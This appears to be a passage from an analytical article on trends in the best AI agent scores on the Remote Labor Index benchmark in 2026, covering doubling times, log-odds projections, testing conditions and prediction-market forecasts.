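Several dates are vague because Scale Labs does not date the entries on its leaderboard. Brand and Burnham reported a best score of 4% in February 2026, which could mean 3.75% or 4.17%. The order of the early entries is also uncertain. If Scale Labs scored Opus 4.5 before Manus 1.6 Max, the Manus agent never held the record.

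The dates of the autumn scores are also uncertain. Anthropic dated Fable 5.1's system card September 1, so the model's score probably came after that. By October 22, Scale Labs listed Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 as the top three and marked only Opus 5.5 as new, which suggests that Opus 5.5 was added last.

Anthropic first published Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% in its benchmark comparisons on the day it announced the model. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, an analyst's article on AI and employment, Hinchcliffe (2026) takes the figure from those comparisons and credits the benchmark to Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety, but doesn't say who ran the agent.

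Scale Labs most likely organized the judging. Nearly all of the projects are private, so Anthropic could not have produced a comparable score without help from Scale Labs or the Center. The figure is also consistent with a test on all 240 projects in the index, since 99 out of 240 is 41.25%. But Anthropic may have chosen the scaffold and the budget, which would make the result less comparable with Fable 5's.

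### Did the record quadruple in under eight months?

The Center for AI Safety wrote in its July post that the best score had "more than quadrupled in under eight months." This is true but understated if measured from the launch, because Fable 5's 38 projects are 6.3 times Manus's six. Compared with the previous leader, Opus 4.6, the score had not quite quadrupled. It was 3.8 times as high, or 3.9 times using the first published figure of 16.1%.

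The phrase best matches Opus 4.5's 3.75%, which Fable 5 beat by a factor of 4.2, but the Center's chart of earlier results omits that model. More likely, the Center combined the time since launch with a rough comparison to a model that took the lead later. DoNews described the rise since launch as more than sixfold, which is the better summary.

### How long did the score take to double?

A doubling time makes periods of different lengths comparable. If a score rises from *s*₁ to *s*₂ in *t* months, and grows at a constant percentage rate, it doubles every

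*t* × ln 2 ÷ ln(*s*₂ ÷ *s*₁)

months. From the launch to Fable 5, *t* is 8.0 and the ratio is 6.33, which gives 3.0 months. The same formula gives very different answers for other periods:

| Period | Change in best score | Length | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to Fable 5 | 2.5% to 15.8% | 8.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Fable 5 to Opus 5.5 | 15.8% to 21.25% | 3.7 months | 8.7 months |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 15.8% to 41.3% | 4.3 months | 3.1 months |
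| Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 | 21.25% to 41.3% | 18 days | 19 days |
| Launch to Fable 5.2 | 2.5% to 41.3% | 12.3 months | 3.0 months |

In late October, this calculation would have shown that progress had slowed to a third of its earlier pace. Less than three weeks later, it would no longer have shown a slowdown. If growth had continued at its pace up to July, the best score would have been about 37% on October 22 and 43% on November 9. Opus 5.5 scored far below that trend, and Fable 5.2 almost matched it.

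The period before Fable 5 was just as uneven. The best score doubled roughly every four to seven months from the launch until February, when it was about 4%, and about every two months from then until July. New records come from individual model releases, and in July the Center published results for Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 together. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both beat Opus 4.6 but never held the record because Fable 5 scored higher. If the Center had published their results earlier, the best score would have risen in smaller steps.

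Dating the scores by model release lengthens the doubling time to 3.6 months. Fable 5 came out on June 9, so by this measure the rise to Fable 5.2 took five months rather than 4.3. The first update to Fable 5 added five projects in 12 weeks, and the second added 56 in ten weeks.

The first doubling time is also imprecise because it starts from only six successes. Treating the scores of Manus and Fable 5 as independent gives a 95% interval for their ratio of about 2.7 to 14.7, which corresponds to a doubling time of two to five and a half months. But chance is a poor explanation for the November jump. McNemar's test, applied to Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, gives a statistic of at least 48² ÷ 150, or about 15, which equally good models would produce less than one time in 10,000. The corresponding minimum for Opus 5.5 against Fable 5 is only 1.9, so the smaller rise up to October could be partly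 luck.

### Why the score can't keep doubling

The score can't exceed 100%, so from 41.3% it can double only once more. If it doubled every three months, it would reach about 83% in February 2027 and pass 100% in March. Hinchcliffe warns against projecting the three-month pace to 2030 for this reason, but the projection fails years earlier.

Growth in percentage points understates the early progress. The record rose by 13 points in the eight months before Fable 5's result and by 25 points in the four months after it, but the first rise, from six projects to 38, was a large change in what agents could do.

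Log-odds avoid both problems. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the automation rate. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, lower scores have negative log-odds, and no finite value corresponds to 100%. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds. This raises a score of 2.5% to about 5%, but a score of 50% only to 67%, because there are fewer failures left to turn into successes.

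| Agent | Automation rate | Failures per success | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 39.0 | −3.66 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 33.3 | −3.51 |
| Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 25.7 | −3.25 |
| Opus 4.6 (Claude Cowork) | 4.17% | 23.0 | −3.14 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 5.3 | −1.67 |
| Fable 5.1 | 17.92% | 4.6 | −1.52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.83% | 3.8 | −1.34 |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 3.7 | −1.31 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 1.4 | −0.35 |

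On this scale the best score rose by 0.25 a month from the launch to Fable 5 and slightly faster, by 0.31 a month, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, although the doubling times for the two periods are almost the same. Growth up to October is still slow, at 0.10 a month.

If the log-odds rise steadily, the score follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50% and flattens as it approaches 100%. At the average pace since the launch, 0.27 in log-odds a month, the best score would reach 80% in late May 2027. At the pace of July to October, it would take until about May 2028, so the choice of period makes a difference of about a year. Both dates assume that progress doesn't fall behind the curve, but it could, because the projects that agents still fail may need abilities that improve slowly.

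### What changed besides the models

Better models explain only part of the rise. The improved set-up of 2026 could account for up to ten of Fable 5's 38 successes. Without those ten, the doubling time from the benchmark's launch to Fable 5 would be 3.6 months instead of three. The set-up therefore doesn't explain most of the growth, unless it helped Fable 5 much more than it helped Opus 4.8.

It is less clear how the later models were tested. Many of the coding results on Scale Labs' overview page name the scaffold and the reasoning effort, such as "Claude Code" and "xHigh," but the Remote Labor Index entries name only the model. If the Center kept its default limit of $50 per project for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, a third of Fable 5's limit, then the apparent slowdown in October understates how much the models had improved.

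Even with the same dollar limit, conditions would have changed, because Fable 5.2 is cheaper than Fable 5 and the same budget buys 25% more output. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 also generates output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, so an agent could fit more drafts and revisions into a 24-hour run.

Results on other benchmarks partly suggest where the November jump came from. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, considers the Remote Labor Index result a large and important gain, while many other official benchmarks barely moved. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, the share of tasks completed in full rose only from 53% to 55%. Opus 5.5 still did better on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two tests of office work. But on BenchCAD, which tests computer-aided design, the score without tools rose from 49% to 75%.

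The index has many 3D and architecture projects, so better design skills could have produced a much larger gain on the index than on office documents. This makes it more likely that the jump reflects a real improvement in the model, though a better scaffold or a larger budget could also have contributed. A breakdown of the 99 successes by type of work would help separate these explanations.

The evaluators may have changed too. The Decoder says they are at the Center for AI Safety, but the Center's post says that Scale Labs runs the manual evaluations. A change in how strictly they judge would affect the trend, and even a modest one could move the score by several points now that more deliverables are close to the standard. Asking the current evaluators to rejudge a sample of older deliverables, mixed in with new ones, would show whether strictness has changed.

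### How did forecasters do?

Forecasters could predict these scores in a survey that closed on January 25, 2026. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and forecasts about AI, ran it with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The survey covered benchmarks, company revenue, public opinion and other measures of AI progress in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast in the previous year's survey was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue growth.

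One question in the new survey asked for the best Remote Labor Index score at the end of 2026. A prediction market, Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, used the same question and let people bet play money on ranges of scores. Its odds in February, when the record was about 4%, were:

| Best score by December 31, 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6% |
| 10–20% | 20% |
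| 20–30% | 24% |
| 30–40% | 18% |
| 40–50% | 11% |
| 50% or higher | 22% |

The probabilities add up to 101% because of rounding. Their median is about 30%, so traders already expected the record to grow more than sevenfold in ten months. The market was small, with apparently only 20 traders, and the wide spread shows how unsure they were.

Fable 5's result was well ahead of this forecast. If the best score had grown by the same percentage each month, from 4% at the end of February to 30% at the end of December, it would have reached about 9% by July 1, when Fable 5 scored 15.8%. At that rate, it would have reached 19% by late October, so Opus 5.5's 21.25% was only slightly ahead. In November, seven weeks before the end of December, Fable 5.2 passed the median forecast of 30%, reaching a level that traders had given a one-in-three chance.

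The 41.3% score may not settle the bet, because only official releases from Scale AI or the Center for AI Safety count, and Anthropic's announcement is not one. Based on the October leaderboard alone, the answer would have been the 20–30% range. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who decides the outcome, is allowed to count a model released in 2026 even if it is evaluated after the end of the year.

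The rules also limit what the AI may spend. The person settling the question ranks the projects by human cost and takes the cheapest ones, in the same share as the AI completed. The AI's budget is the total human cost of those projects, plus the human cost of the most expensive one among them for each project the AI failed. A low score therefore allows only a small budget.

If project prices follow a log-normal curve, as the working times do, the published mean and median imply that the cheapest 15.8% of projects cost at most about $45 each. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, so its record might not have counted under this rule, depending on its average spending. For a score of 41.3%, that price is about $140, so Fable 5.2 could spend about three times as much per project as Fable 5 and still meet the rule.
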